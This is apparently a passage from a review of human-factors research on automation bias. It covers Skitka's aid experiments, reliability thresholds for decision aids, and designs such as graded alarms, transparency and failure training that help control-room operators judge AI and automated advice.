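### Following an aid when it is wrong

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the details. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They steered, pressed a button as they passed points on a map, and responded when any of four gauges entered a red zone. Half of them also had an aid that announced each event and displayed what to do. The aid was usually right, and the students could check it against perfect instruments.

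The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. It did not announce six, so students could make errors of omission (overlooking a problem because the aid is silent). On six others it displayed a wrong instruction, so they could make errors of commission (following the aid against other evidence). The experimenters had told the students that the gauges and map were always right but that the aid could be wrong.

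| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while those without it missed 3%. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

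On average, the students estimated that the aid's instructions were right 82% of the time, but the true figure was 94%, so overrating the aid does not explain what they did. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. An accurate opinion of the aid would not have protected these students, because they failed to look at the gauges even while underrating the aid.

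Control rooms usually have more than one person, so Skitka's group also compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The second member of each pair shared the monitoring but also had to solve arithmetic problems. Having a partner made no significant difference to either kind of error. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. A second person who sees the same message on the same screen is evidently not an independent check, at least when that person is also busy.

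Professional pilots made the same kind of error. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots trained on aircraft with electronic displays. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning display falsely announced an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, although the experimenters had reminded them that five other indicators could confirm a fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that this message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

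The pilots themselves judged the shutdown to be the less safe choice, which weakens the defence that it followed the rule for acting because an ignored fire does far more harm than a needless shutdown. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots who explained their decisions tended to "remember" confirming signs that had not been there. An operator who says after an incident that she checked the other readings may therefore be sincere but mistaken, so investigators need a log of which screens she opened.

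Aviation Today also reports a separate study in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment automatically sensed the aircraft's state. The difference suggests that the automation contributed to the decision. The fire trial could not establish this because every pilot in it saw the message.

### How accurate an aid has to be

Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled earlier experiments on diagnostic aids and concluded that an aid less than about 70% reliable makes people perform worse than having no aid. Zhang and colleagues put the threshold at 70 to 75%. Designers like such a threshold because it looks like a specification, so it is worth testing against individual experiments.

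In each of two recent experiments by Zhang and colleagues, 36 students sorted easy and difficult shapes into circles and ellipses. They worked with an aid that was right 82% of the time, with one that was right 50% of the time (no better than chance), or with no aid. In both experiments, students took longer with the 50% aid than with no aid, but they were not significantly less accurate. The 82% aid improved accuracy on difficult shapes in the second experiment but had no measurable effect on easy ones.

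So an aid far below 70% slowed these students but did little other harm, presumably because they learned to disregard it. We can't locate the crossover from these experiments because none tested an aid between 50% and 82%. The first experiment probably also understates the harm that the better aid did. Zhang and colleagues excluded four students who were right less than half of the time on difficult shapes when that aid was wrong, reasoning that they were not engaged in the task. These may have been the students who followed the aid most closely.

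The other experiments don't agree on how accurate an aid must be to help either. Dixon and colleagues tested two aids that were both 60% accurate and differed only in whether they produced false alarms or misses. One seriously harmed performance and the other did little harm. Experiments with other miss-prone alarms have found some benefit at just under 70%, though using the alarms took extra attention. Wiczorek and Meyer's 70% accurate aid made students perform worse, but these students were right 81% of the time without it. Skitka's students could handle 84% of events alone, and an aid that was right on 88% helped them overall. An aid seems more likely to help if it is more accurate than the person using it, and a fixed threshold for all tasks doesn't account for this.

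In Skitka's data, the aid raised the rate of correct responses by about 13 percentage points on the events it handled correctly and lowered it by about 52 points on the rest. If those effects stayed the same, the aid would stop helping overall once its reliability fell to roughly 80%. Students would probably become warier if it failed more often, which would lower that threshold. But this calculation counts every error equally. If following a wrong instruction does ten times the harm of missing a routine event, the aid has to be right about 98% of the time to be worth having.

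Reliability is also hard to define when real problems are rare. In these experiments, about half of the trials usually contained a real problem. But in a plant where only 0.5% of events need action, a filter that never raises an alert is right 99.5% of the time. The 95% filter in the earlier example passes the 70% test, though more than nine in ten of its alerts are false. A plant that wants a minimum standard should set separate minimums for the chance that an alert is real and the chance that an event without an alert needs no action.

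Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues later conducted a meta-analysis of the effects of automating more of a task, either by automating later stages or by doing more within a stage. More automation improved performance while the automation worked and worsened it when the automation failed. It also reduced people's situation awareness. The harm was most likely when automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions, as a language-model summary does when it recommends an action.

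Wiczorek and Meyer note that the experiments in this meta-analysis mostly involved monitoring with very reliable systems, so they are more relevant to operators who stop checking than to operators who ignore alarms. Skitka's experiment showed the same pattern within one group of students, who gained about 11 correct responses on 88 routine events and lost about six on the 12 events that the aid got wrong.

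### How one person can do both

Ignoring an aid and following it too readily both save the effort of checking, although one looks like distrust and the other like overtrust. An operator with a full screen can dismiss an alert or accept an instruction without opening the trend behind it. Which she does depends partly on which of the aid's errors she has noticed, and she notices false alarms far more often than misses.

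How often the aid fails also matters. Dixon and colleagues' miss-prone aid failed in 32 of 80 trials, and students who expected this overlooked only 5% of the failures it missed. Skitka's aid failed to announce six events in 100, and students overlooked 41% of them. The difference in failure rates cannot account for the whole gap, because the tasks differed too. Dixon's students had one gauge and at least 18 seconds, while Skitka's had four gauges and a map, and a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds. Still, the comparison suggests that as engineers make a plant's filter more accurate, operators may have less reason to look for its errors and may catch a smaller share of them.

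In Zhang and colleagues' first experiment, the same students used both aids. They were less accurate when the 82% aid was wrong than when it was right, but whether the 50% aid was right or wrong made no significant difference to their accuracy. The students in Dixon's false-alarm group showed both faults with a single aid, hesitating over true alerts and accepting a third of the false ones.

Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people gave too little weight to a good aid, and still some to a poor one, because they treat an aid as a team-mate and so give some weight to both its advice and their own judgement, whatever its quality. They cite research on advice between people, in which experts accepted about 20% of novices' advice and novices accepted no more than 40% of the advice they were offered. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, students' confidence in their own judgement did not predict how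 much they used the aid, which counts against the common idea that people weigh trust in the system against confidence in themselves.

That explanation fits the pilots less well, because they followed the fire message completely. A person who follows a wrong cue may not have looked at the other evidence, may have looked at it and discounted it, or may have looked at it without taking it in. These failures call for different remedies. Making the evidence easier to reach may help an operator who did not look, but it will do little for one who read the gauge as confirming what she expected.

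### From scripted aids to learned systems

None of these experiments closely resembles real operating work. Wiczorek and Meyer's lasted an hour and Zhang's took three hours in total, so neither could show how an operator's trust changes over months when the aid rarely fails. The students had no real plant at risk and had never seen a real upset. Working operators know the equipment, which should help them recognise an implausible alert, but the fire trial shows that professional training does not reliably prevent automation bias. Probability matching among paid or course-credit volunteers is weaker evidence about how often a reactor operator would leave an alarm unanswered.

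The scripted aids are probably easier to judge than learned systems, because experimenters usually spread the errors over the session and participants can learn a stable error rate within an hour. With a learned filter, an operator might see hundreds of correct results and then several errors in a row, during an upset that is new to both her and the filter. The recent experiments by Zhang's and Jackson's groups refine the older findings but don't test errors that cluster in this way.

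The closest evidence on learned systems comes from other kinds of work. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. An AI system raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, cutting their errors by nearly three-quarters. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining errors to automation bias. On these figures, following the system's mistakes led to wrong answers in fewer than 2% of cases, far fewer than the system prevented. This favours using such a system, provided the errors it introduces are no more dangerous than those it removes.

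*Bias in the Loop* describes a much larger experiment, in which 2,784 participants checked values that an AI had extracted from tables in companies' greenhouse-gas reports. They saw the tables and could accept each value or flag it as wrong. An operator who compares a language model's summary with the alarm log does a similar task while also running a plant. In both experiments, participants could see the source material, just as Skitka's students could see the gauges. When a filter hides an alarm, the operator has nothing on her screen to check the filter's decision against.

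## Laboratory experiments on designs that help operators judge alerts

An on/off alert doesn't show how likely it is to be real or why the system raised it. Designers can add that information to the screen, and instructors can show operators how an aid fails. Much of the evidence on these remedies comes from the Technical University of Berlin, where researchers gave students a few hours of simulated control-room work with scripted aids.

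### Alarms with more than two levels

A likelihood alarm has several levels, each indicating a different chance that the problem is real (Balaud and Manzey, 2015). For example, a yellow light might mean a possible fault and a red light a probable one. An operator who is short of time can then respond to red lights and leave yellow ones.

In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014) gave 44 students an alarm with one, two or three warning colours. The students did mental arithmetic while an automatic system inspected 100 containers of a chemical, about 30 of them faulty. They had five seconds to decide whether to repair each container, using only the alarm. All three alarms were equally sensitive, and each raised 68 alerts. The experimenters told the students how often each colour was right. Students lost as many points for a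 needless repair as for a missed fault.

| Warning colours | Alerts, with the chance that each is real | Alerts acted on | Needless repairs (estimate) | Missed faults (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 68 red (43%) | 38 | 22 | 14 |
| Red, yellow | 16 red (88%), 52 yellow (29%) | 16 red, 12 yellow | 10 | 12 |
| Red, amber, yellow | 16 red (88%), 18 amber (50%), 34 yellow (18%) | 16 red, 12 amber, 1 yellow | 9 | 10 |

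The estimates assume that students chose at random among alerts of the same colour, since they had no other information.

Students made fewer wrong decisions with each added colour because they made fewer needless repairs. Missed faults did not differ significantly, but with about 15 students per group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a fall from 14 to 10. Performance on the arithmetic did not improve, although it had in an earlier experiment that Wiczorek and Manzey reported in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*. Students in that earlier experiment acted on about 70% of alarms from an on/off system, compared with 99% of red and 31% of yellow alerts from a graded one.

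The stricter threshold, rather than the extra colours, may have been what helped. Students with three colours acted on 28 of the 34 red and amber alerts and ignored all but one of the yellow ones, so they used the system like an on/off alarm with a stricter threshold. *Do we really need more stages?* tested this possibility. People discriminated better with either a three-colour alarm or a strictly set on/off alarm than with a loosely set on/off alarm. They missed the fewest faults with the strict alarm, even though the alarm itself missed more of them. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, an experiment on cockpit traffic alerts, found no benefit from three levels over two.

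Yellow lights could do harm where a miss is much worse than a false response. The students ignored 33 of 34 yellow alerts that had an 18% chance of being real. They were right to, because the experiment penalized misses and false responses equally, so acting was justified only above a 50% chance. If a miss were 50 times as bad as a false response, the threshold would be 2%, and ignoring the same alerts would be a mistake. Operators who learn to ignore routine yellow alerts may also ignore one that matters.

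### Showing the system's confidence

Designers can instead show the percentage chance that each alert is real. In the earlier example, where the filter shows the operator 109 alerts a day, an alert that barely passes the threshold would be marked 0.5%, and one with a score typical of real problems would be marked 53%. If a missed problem is still 50 times as bad as a false response, the operator should act only on alerts above 2%. She would then respond to about 48 alerts a day instead of 109. False responses would fall from about 100 to 39 a day, missed problems would rise from 0.5 to 1.1, and her average daily loss would fall from 125 to 94.

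An engineer could get the same result by raising the filter's threshold and displaying no percentages. The percentages help only when the operator can combine them with information that the filter lacks. She may have other evidence, such as a call from a colleague beside the pump, or she may know that a miss in this case would be far worse than usual. If it would be 1,000 times as bad as a false response, she should act on anything above 0.1%, which includes every alert the filter shows her.

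The displayed probability also has to be accurate. If developers trained the model on balanced data and skipped the base-rate correction, an operator who trusts the displayed probability is worse informed than one who sees no number. Engineers can test its accuracy by collecting the alerts that the system marked as, for example, 10% likely and checking whether about 10% of them were real.

The experiments with coloured alarms are only indirect evidence that people would use percentages well. The students did respond more to alerts that were more likely to be correct, but the experimenters had told them the true chances, which stayed fixed. A learned system's confidence may be wrong during the kinds of upset missing from its training data, and the experiments did not include misleading confidence.

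### Letting operators check the raw data

An operator who can open the readings behind an alert can check whether it is real instead of guessing. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, measured how much this changes people's behaviour in four experiments with 256 participants. Participants again inspected containers while doing arithmetic. The alarm sounded for 80% of faulty containers and 40% of good ones. The researchers varied the share of faulty containers across five groups, so that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of a group's alarms were real.

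In the first experiment, students had no way to check an alarm. Of the 35 students whose alarms were real half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them. In the second experiment, students could open a heat image that always showed the container's true state, but each check took about eight seconds and interrupted their arithmetic. With this option, no student in the groups with the least trustworthy alarms ignored nearly all of them. Students checked most alarms even when nine in ten were false.

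Students whose alarms were real only 10% of the time responded correctly to 98% of them, compared with 82% for students whose alarms were real 70% of the time and 87% for those whose alarms were real 90% of the time. The two groups with more reliable alarms made worse decisions because they more often acted on alarms without checking.

Checking alarms slowed the students down. When one alarm in ten is real, finding each fault takes ten checks, or 80 seconds. Students whose alarms were real half the time or less completed about 61 arithmetic orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Because both kinds of error carried equal penalties, they could have scored well by ignoring most of these alarms. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people find it worse to ignore a true alarm than to act on a false one, which would be a sensible bias in a real plant.

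The third experiment lengthened each check to about 14 seconds, and students checked only slightly less often. The fourth kept the eight-second check but added another task. Students for whom 10% of alarms were real went back to ignoring most of them, and those for whom 70% were real followed most of them without checking. Extra workload therefore changed behaviour more than a longer check did, but a check in a plant may take minutes, especially if someone has to walk to the equipment.

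Easy access also led students to check containers that had raised no alert. In the second experiment, when the absence of an alert was right 93% of the time, students checked about 40% of these containers, or about 9% with the extra task. When it was right 98% of the time, or wrong once in 50, they hardly ever checked. These results suggest that easy access would probably do little to make operators check the silence of a filter that is wrong only once in 3,800 events.

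### Explaining the advice

An explanation should let the operator judge each piece of advice instead of relying on the aid's general record. It can include the aid's goal, its reasoning, and the predicted result of accepting the advice. Researchers call the amount of such information "transparency".

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) reports the most detailed test here. In 120 missions, 193 participants chose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send to a search area. The right choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle. The importance of each factor varied by mission. Hazards on a vehicle's route, such as thunderstorms, changed its values on these factors, and a map showed the hazards and their effects.

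An aid recommended one vehicle as Plan A and offered the other as Plan B. It sometimes overlooked a hazard or miscalculated a hazard's effect. For half the participants, both its information and its advice were right on 90% of missions, and for the other half on 65%. Participants had up to 60 seconds to choose a plan and say whether the aid's information was accurate. After each mission, they learned whether they and the aid had been right.

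Everyone saw the aid's final scores for both vehicles. Half of the participants also saw a symbol for each hazard the aid had counted and the amount it had added or subtracted for that hazard. If the aid had overlooked a thunderstorm, the symbol was missing, and these participants could notice this by comparing the display with the map.

| Result | Basic display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct plan and judged its information correctly | 88% | 94% |
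| Time for a correct decision | 18.0 s | 13.5 s |
| Self-rated workload (0–100) | 57.6 | 53.0 |
| Rejected a wrong plan from the 90% aid | 67% | 65% |

Participants with the basic display scored worse on the first measure when they had the less reliable aid, but with the fuller display the aid's reliability made no significant difference. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that an aid's frequent errors led people to reject its good advice, and that the explanation prevented this. Their measure does not quite establish that conclusion, because it also counts people as failing if they accepted the right plan but misjudged the information behind it. They found the same pattern on the 90 missions that were identical for both aids, so the effect looks solid, but part of it may be that people spotted errors better, not that they rejected good advice less often.

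The explanation did not help people reject wrong advice. With either display, people using the 90% reliable aid failed to reject about a third of its wrong plans. With the fuller display, participants rejected 76% of wrong plans from the less reliable aid but 65% from the more reliable one. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people looked less closely at the explanation when the aid was rarely wrong. Without eye-tracking, they could not tell whether this was the reason or whether people looked at the explanation but did not understand it.

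In this experiment, participants' reported trust depended on the aid's reliability and did not change with the display, although designers often claim that explanation corrects misplaced trust. The fuller display helped people use good advice, which remedies distrust, but left overtrust unchanged.

In other studies that Gegoff and colleagues review, transparency usually made people more accurate at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. In an experiment with a swarm of vehicles, it raised accuracy and trust whether the aid was right 70% or 90% of the time. Some studies found no benefit, and at least one found that people became less accurate because they leaned towards agreeing with the aid. In most studies, the added information left decision times the same or shortened them, but in others it slowed decisions.

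Gegoff and colleagues think their participants became faster because the explanation used symbols and bars, whereas other studies typically used text. Language-model summaries may not make operators faster in the same way, because they give explanations in sentences. Another advantage of the fuller display was that participants could compare it with a correct map. A persuasive paragraph that the operator cannot compare with anything gives her a reason to agree whether or not the advice is right, and it probably takes her longer to read.

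### Training on the aid's failures

Instructors can let operators experience an aid's mistakes before relying on it. The Berlin group studied this with a simulated spacecraft life-support system, in which valves blocked, pipes leaked and sensors failed. An aid raised an alarm, named the fault and proposed a repair. Participants could verify each diagnosis by calling up tank levels, flow rates and graphs.

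In one experiment, Manzey, Bahner and Hüper gave some participants false diagnoses during training and only warned the others that the aid might fail. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports that participants who had experienced false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. They did not check the plant any more often while the aid was silent.

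Bahner and colleagues then ran the opposite test with 24 engineering students, one of whom they excluded. They warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid also failed to announce two of the ten faults in training, and the instructors made sure those students noticed. During the 100-minute test, the aid missed two faults and, at the end, gave one false diagnosis.

| Behaviour in the test | Warned only | Also experienced missed faults |
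|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Training on missed faults made students watch the plant more closely and greatly reduced the number who overlooked the first miss. Students who had only received a warning learned the same lesson from that first miss, before the second one occurred. The training taught students that the aid could miss faults, but it did not make them more cautious about the aid's diagnoses of the faults it found.

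Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, studied how receiving a false diagnosis from an automated aid affects people's response to the next one. The participants were 88 engineering students who had passed a test of diagnosing faults by hand. Half received a false diagnosis at the start of the session, and all received one at the end. Nine of the 44 students who had not received an earlier false diagnosis followed the final one (20%), compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%). Whether the aid had given five or 20 correct diagnoses beforehand made no significant difference.

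The gain in checking was much smaller. In the groups with the longer sessions, students who had met an early failure opened 97% of the relevant readings, compared with 92% for the others. Checking was not always enough to stop students from following a false diagnosis. Of the 11 who followed the final one, five had opened every reading they needed to reject it. When Reichenbach and colleagues questioned these five, four seemed to have taken in little or nothing of what they had looked at. The fifth apparently knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

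The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* states that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The Berlin results are consistent with this if "prevent" means eliminate, since some students still followed the aid after experiencing its failures. But a fall from 20% to 4.5% is useful if it lasts. These experiments measured the effect within hours, so they don't show whether it would last the months that a control-room operator may go without seeing a failure.

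### Asking for the operator's judgement first

Opening the right readings helps little if the operator already has the aid's diagnosis in mind. A system could instead withhold its diagnosis until she has recorded her own, which would make her answer independent of the aid's unless both rely on the same faulty sensor. She would then act if the two diagnoses agree and look again if they differ.

Suppose an operator answers yes-or-no questions before seeing the aid's answers. She is wrong about 10% of the time, the aid is wrong about 5% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 14% of questions, and the aid is right in about two-thirds of those cases, which tempts her to accept its answer. If she always does, her error rate is the same 5% as the aid's, and she gains nothing by answering first. The design helps only if she responds to disagreement by gathering more evidence,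 such as a reading from a separate gauge.

This design causes delay, which matters when a reactor is eleven minutes from automatic shutdown, as in the valve example. Gegoff's group and the Berlin group showed people the aid's advice from the start, so their experiments do not test this design. However, four students in those experiments looked at every relevant reading without taking it in, which is the problem the design addresses.

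### A reactor display that follows the operator's reasoning

*Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) combines several of these features in one display for a commercial reactor's control room. Cho and Lee began with the decision ladder, Jens Rasmussen's account of the steps between noticing an alert and choosing an action. They worked out what information an operator needs at each step up to the diagnosis and arranged the screen in the order of the steps.

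The operator first sees the most likely abnormal condition and the number of the matching procedure. She can click on the condition to see other candidates and the model's confidence in each. The screen then shows the predicted time until the reactor shuts down automatically. Next, a diagram of the plant colours each system red, orange or yellow according to how much it contributed to the diagnosis. Finally, a table shows whether the plant meets the written conditions for entering the procedure, and a notice appears if the software detects a possible sensor fault. Selecting any item opens its readings and trends on the same screen.

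No operators have tested the display. Cho and Lee describe its design and implementation, and their July 2026 conference slides list an evaluation with operators as future work. Their statement that it reduces mental load and improves situation awareness is therefore a prediction.

Busy operators may not check the alternative diagnoses and their confidence levels, which are behind a click, since the students in Manzey's experiments made fewer such checks when they had more to do. Operators also see the leading diagnosis before the evidence, so they may read the evidence as confirming it. The table of entry conditions looks more promising because it compares the diagnosis with criteria that engineers wrote independently of the model. Cho and Lee could test these points by giving operators some wrong diagnoses during a busy period and recording which panels they open and which procedure they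 choose.

### Applying the features to filters, summaries and escalation

The experiments used alarms and diagnoses about events that people could see. A filter hides the event, a summary contains several claims, and an escalation changes who sees an alert and how soon. Each design feature therefore needs a different form for filtering, summarizing and escalating.

| Feature | Filter | Summary | Escalation |
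|---|---|---|---|
| Graded likelihood | A visible middle level for alarms that the filter is unsure about | A separate grade for each claim | A stated likelihood beside the new priority |
| Confidence | Percentages corrected for the plant's base rate | Percentages that engineers have tested on past logs | Separate figures for likelihood and consequence |
| Raw data | Hidden alarms one click away, in time order | A link from each claim to the alarms and trends behind it | The same readings for the supervisor as for the operator |
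| Explanation | The supposed cause of each hidden alarm | Readings for and against the diagnosis | The old priority and the reason for changing it |
| Own judgement first | A sample of events that she sorts before seeing the filter's choice | A diagnosis that appears after hers, with a way to skip the wait | A supervisor who assesses the alarms before seeing the ranking |
| Failure training | Drills with a hidden real alarm | Drills with an omitted alarm and others with a false cause | Drills in which the most urgent alarm stays low on the list |

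These features add back some of the work that the learned system saved. Checking all 109 of the day's alerts would take about 15 minutes at eight seconds each, but nine hours at five minutes each. Plants will have to reserve the slower checks for decisions that could do serious harm. They will also have to update the drills when retraining changes how a system fails, since the Berlin students' caution about one function did not carry over to another.

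The valve example shows why the content of an explanation matters. The filter hid the low-oil-pressure alarm because it treated the alarm as the effect of a pump trip that never happened. A confidence display might have shown 99% and reassured the operator. The words "hidden: result of pump trip" next to a pump that was still running would have exposed the mistake if she had read them. The vehicle experiment gives reason to doubt that people read such explanations closely when an aid is almost always right.

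## Simulator experiments in control rooms

In a control-room simulator, a computer model of a plant responds to what the participant does, so a wrong valve setting can make the pressure fall and set off more alarms. Researchers can therefore measure what happens to the simulated plant as well as how quickly participants act. They can also include written procedures, trend graphs, a supervisor and dozens of irrelevant alarms, so that participants have to divide their attention between these and the AI aid.

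### Aids that follow written rules

In the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study of alarm displays, six two-person crews of professional reactor operators each worked through 16 simulated events, two with each of eight versions of the alarm system. The versions differed in how many alarms the software removed, in whether it hid minor alarms or only ranked them lower, and in whether alarms appeared on tiles, on tiles with a message list, or inside the plant diagrams. The crews performed acceptably with every version, although they pointed out many strengths and weaknesses in the designs.

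Alarm design may still make a difference. Six crews are too few to reveal a modest effect, and crews in a simulator know that something is about to go wrong. Trained crews also have other ways of finding out what the plant is doing, so they can probably work around a mediocre alarm system for the length of a test. A large effect in an experiment with students may therefore not hold for trained crews.

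Simonson and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations*, simulated upsets in a petrochemical plant and measured flaring, the burning of gas that the plant cannot process. Rationalised alarms, which changed what people had to read, lowered workload but left flaring about the same. Automation that moved the plant itself to a safe state reduced both. A workload questionnaire is therefore not enough evidence that an alarm project will reduce flaring or accidents.

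*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) summarises a 2012 nuclear experiment in which Hsieh's group gave 32 graduate students software that helped them find the right procedure for an abnormal condition. With it, the students made 25% fewer errors, decided 25% faster and had a lower mental workload. The group did not measure situation awareness, so the students may have found the right procedure without understanding why it was right.

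### One experiment behind several papers

Researchers in Turin and Dublin also measured situation awareness when they tested a partly learned aid in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) describe the design in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*. The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with a few doctoral students and professors, and their average age was 25. After about an hour of training, each participant dealt with three faults, spending 15 to 18 minutes on each. The plant had 80 alarms, including nuisance alarms that the researchers had added.

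In the pressure-control fault, the controller that maintains the pressure in the methanol tank fails. Nitrogen stops flowing in while a pump keeps drawing methanol out, so the pressure drops. The participant has to set the nitrogen flow by hand.

In the nitrogen-supply fault, the main supply fails and the backup takes two minutes to start. Until then, the participant can slow the pump to limit the fall in pressure.

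In the cooling fault scenario, a temperature controller fails in the section that recovers heat from the product. Adjusting the cooling water by hand does not work, so the participant has to call a supervisor, who sends someone into the plant. Meanwhile, many other alarms sound, and the participant must keep the reactor from overheating.

The researchers gave four groups different kinds of support.

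| Group | Alarm colours by priority | Procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | On paper | No |
| 2 | Yes | On paper | No |
| 3 | Yes | On screen | No |
| 4 | Yes | On screen | Yes |

Amazu and colleagues call the colours alarm rationalisation, though the only difference on the screen was that alarms appeared in yellow, orange or red instead of white. After the pressure-control fault, participants without colours gave 2.8 out of 5 for help in telling priorities apart, compared with 4.4 for those who had colours and the same paper procedures. Participants' behaviour is better evidence, because that question comes close to asking people whether they had the colours. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, observed that people without colours reacted more slowly and opened more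 plant diagrams than they needed. Some followed the wrong procedure because they did not know which alarm was critical.

Three papers compare groups 3 and 4, the only comparison that isolates the effect of the AI advice. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) compares 23 people without the aid to 25 with it. Abbas and colleagues report the same group sizes but give the total as 47 instead of 48. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) analyses 41 people. All three papers draw on the same 92-person experiment, so agreement between them does not show that the results have been replicated.

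### How the aid arrives at its advice

The aid's core is an influence diagram, a network of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depends on the variables pointing to it. The diagram also contains the actions the operator can take and the cost of each possible outcome. Mietkiewicz and colleagues filled in most of the tables from the physics of the plant and from expert knowledge.

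The aid finds a fault by looking for readings that do not fit together. For readings *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on, it computes

conflict = log [ P(*e*₁) × P(*e*₂) × … ÷ P(*e*₁, *e*₂, …) ]

The top of the fraction is how often the readings would coincide if they were unrelated, and the bottom is how often they would coincide according to the diagram. A positive result means the combination is unlikely.

Suppose that automatic control is on 90% of the time and that the nitrogen flow is low 5% of the time, mostly under manual control. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide 4.5% of the time. If the diagram gives them only a 0.9% probability of occurring together, the ratio of the two figures is 5 and its natural logarithm is 1.6, so the aid registers a conflict. It then adds a possible fault to the list. If a control fault is present 1% of the time, all three would coincide by chance 0.045% of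 the time. The diagram might give them a joint probability of 0.855%, because a control fault produces exactly this pattern. The logarithm is now −2.9, so the conflict is gone and the aid reports a control fault.

Next, the aid predicts the following ten minutes in one-minute steps. For each minute, it calculates the tank pressure from the mass of nitrogen and the space the gas fills, then uses that pressure as the starting point for the next minute. For each possible action, it multiplies the cost of every outcome by its probability and adds up the results. A tank explosion counts as a loss of about $1 million, so an action that leaves a 2% chance of one has an expected loss of about $20,000 from explosion alone. The aid recommends the action with the lowest total.

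The diagram works with ranges, so for the pressure-control fault it can only recommend a nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. A second program supplies an exact number, which was 5.6 for this fault. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. Here the score falls as the plant's readings move away from their targets. The aid shows the exact number only if it lies inside the diagram's range, and otherwise shows the range alone.

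This check limits the harm that the learned program can do, but it cannot detect an error in the range. If a broken sensor causes the diagram to give the wrong diagnosis, the check will pass any number inside the resulting wrong range. Only the exact setting comes from a learned program, so the experiment is weaker evidence about aids whose diagnosis also comes from training data.

Participants saw the advice in a box on the same screen as the alarm list and the full procedures. It named the fault, its possible consequences and the steps to take. A button beside the advice let them acknowledge it, and the button blinked whenever the advice changed.

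### Faster action, similar outcomes

People with the aid acted sooner on all three faults. The table gives the average times, in seconds, that Mietkiewicz and colleagues report for the 21 people in each group. In the pressure-control fault, for example, the first action is switching the nitrogen valve to manual, and the corrective action is moving it to the right setting.

| Fault | First action, without aid | First action, with aid | Corrective action, without aid | Corrective action, with aid |
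|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
| Cooling | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

The differences in the first action are significant for the two nitrogen faults but not for the cooling fault. For the corrective action, only the difference for the nitrogen-supply fault is significant.

Much of the gain probably came from earlier notice, because the aid could identify a fault before any alarm sounded. Experimenters asked most participants a first question about the situation around the sixth minute of a run. According to *Lessons Learnt*, they could ask aided participants as early as the second minute because the advice had already appeared. A head start of up to four minutes is long enough to explain why first actions came about three minutes sooner. An ordinary alarm set to trigger earlier might have achieved part of the gain.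 No group in the experiment received an early warning without advice, so the contribution of the advice itself is unknown.

The aid also did not help everyone equally. In the pressure-control fault, participants with the aid took an average of 107 seconds to make their first action, with a standard deviation of 131 seconds, so some must have acted almost at once while others took far longer. *Lessons Learnt* reports that several participants did not immediately notice the advice, which fits this spread.

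Mietkiewicz and colleagues also graded performance by how long people took to clear the low-pressure alarm. The fastest quarter counted as optimal, the next quarter as good and the slower half as poor. The aided group did better on the nitrogen faults, but the groups did not differ on the cooling fault. Because these grades rank participants against one another, half of them would count as poor even if everyone had kept the plant safe.

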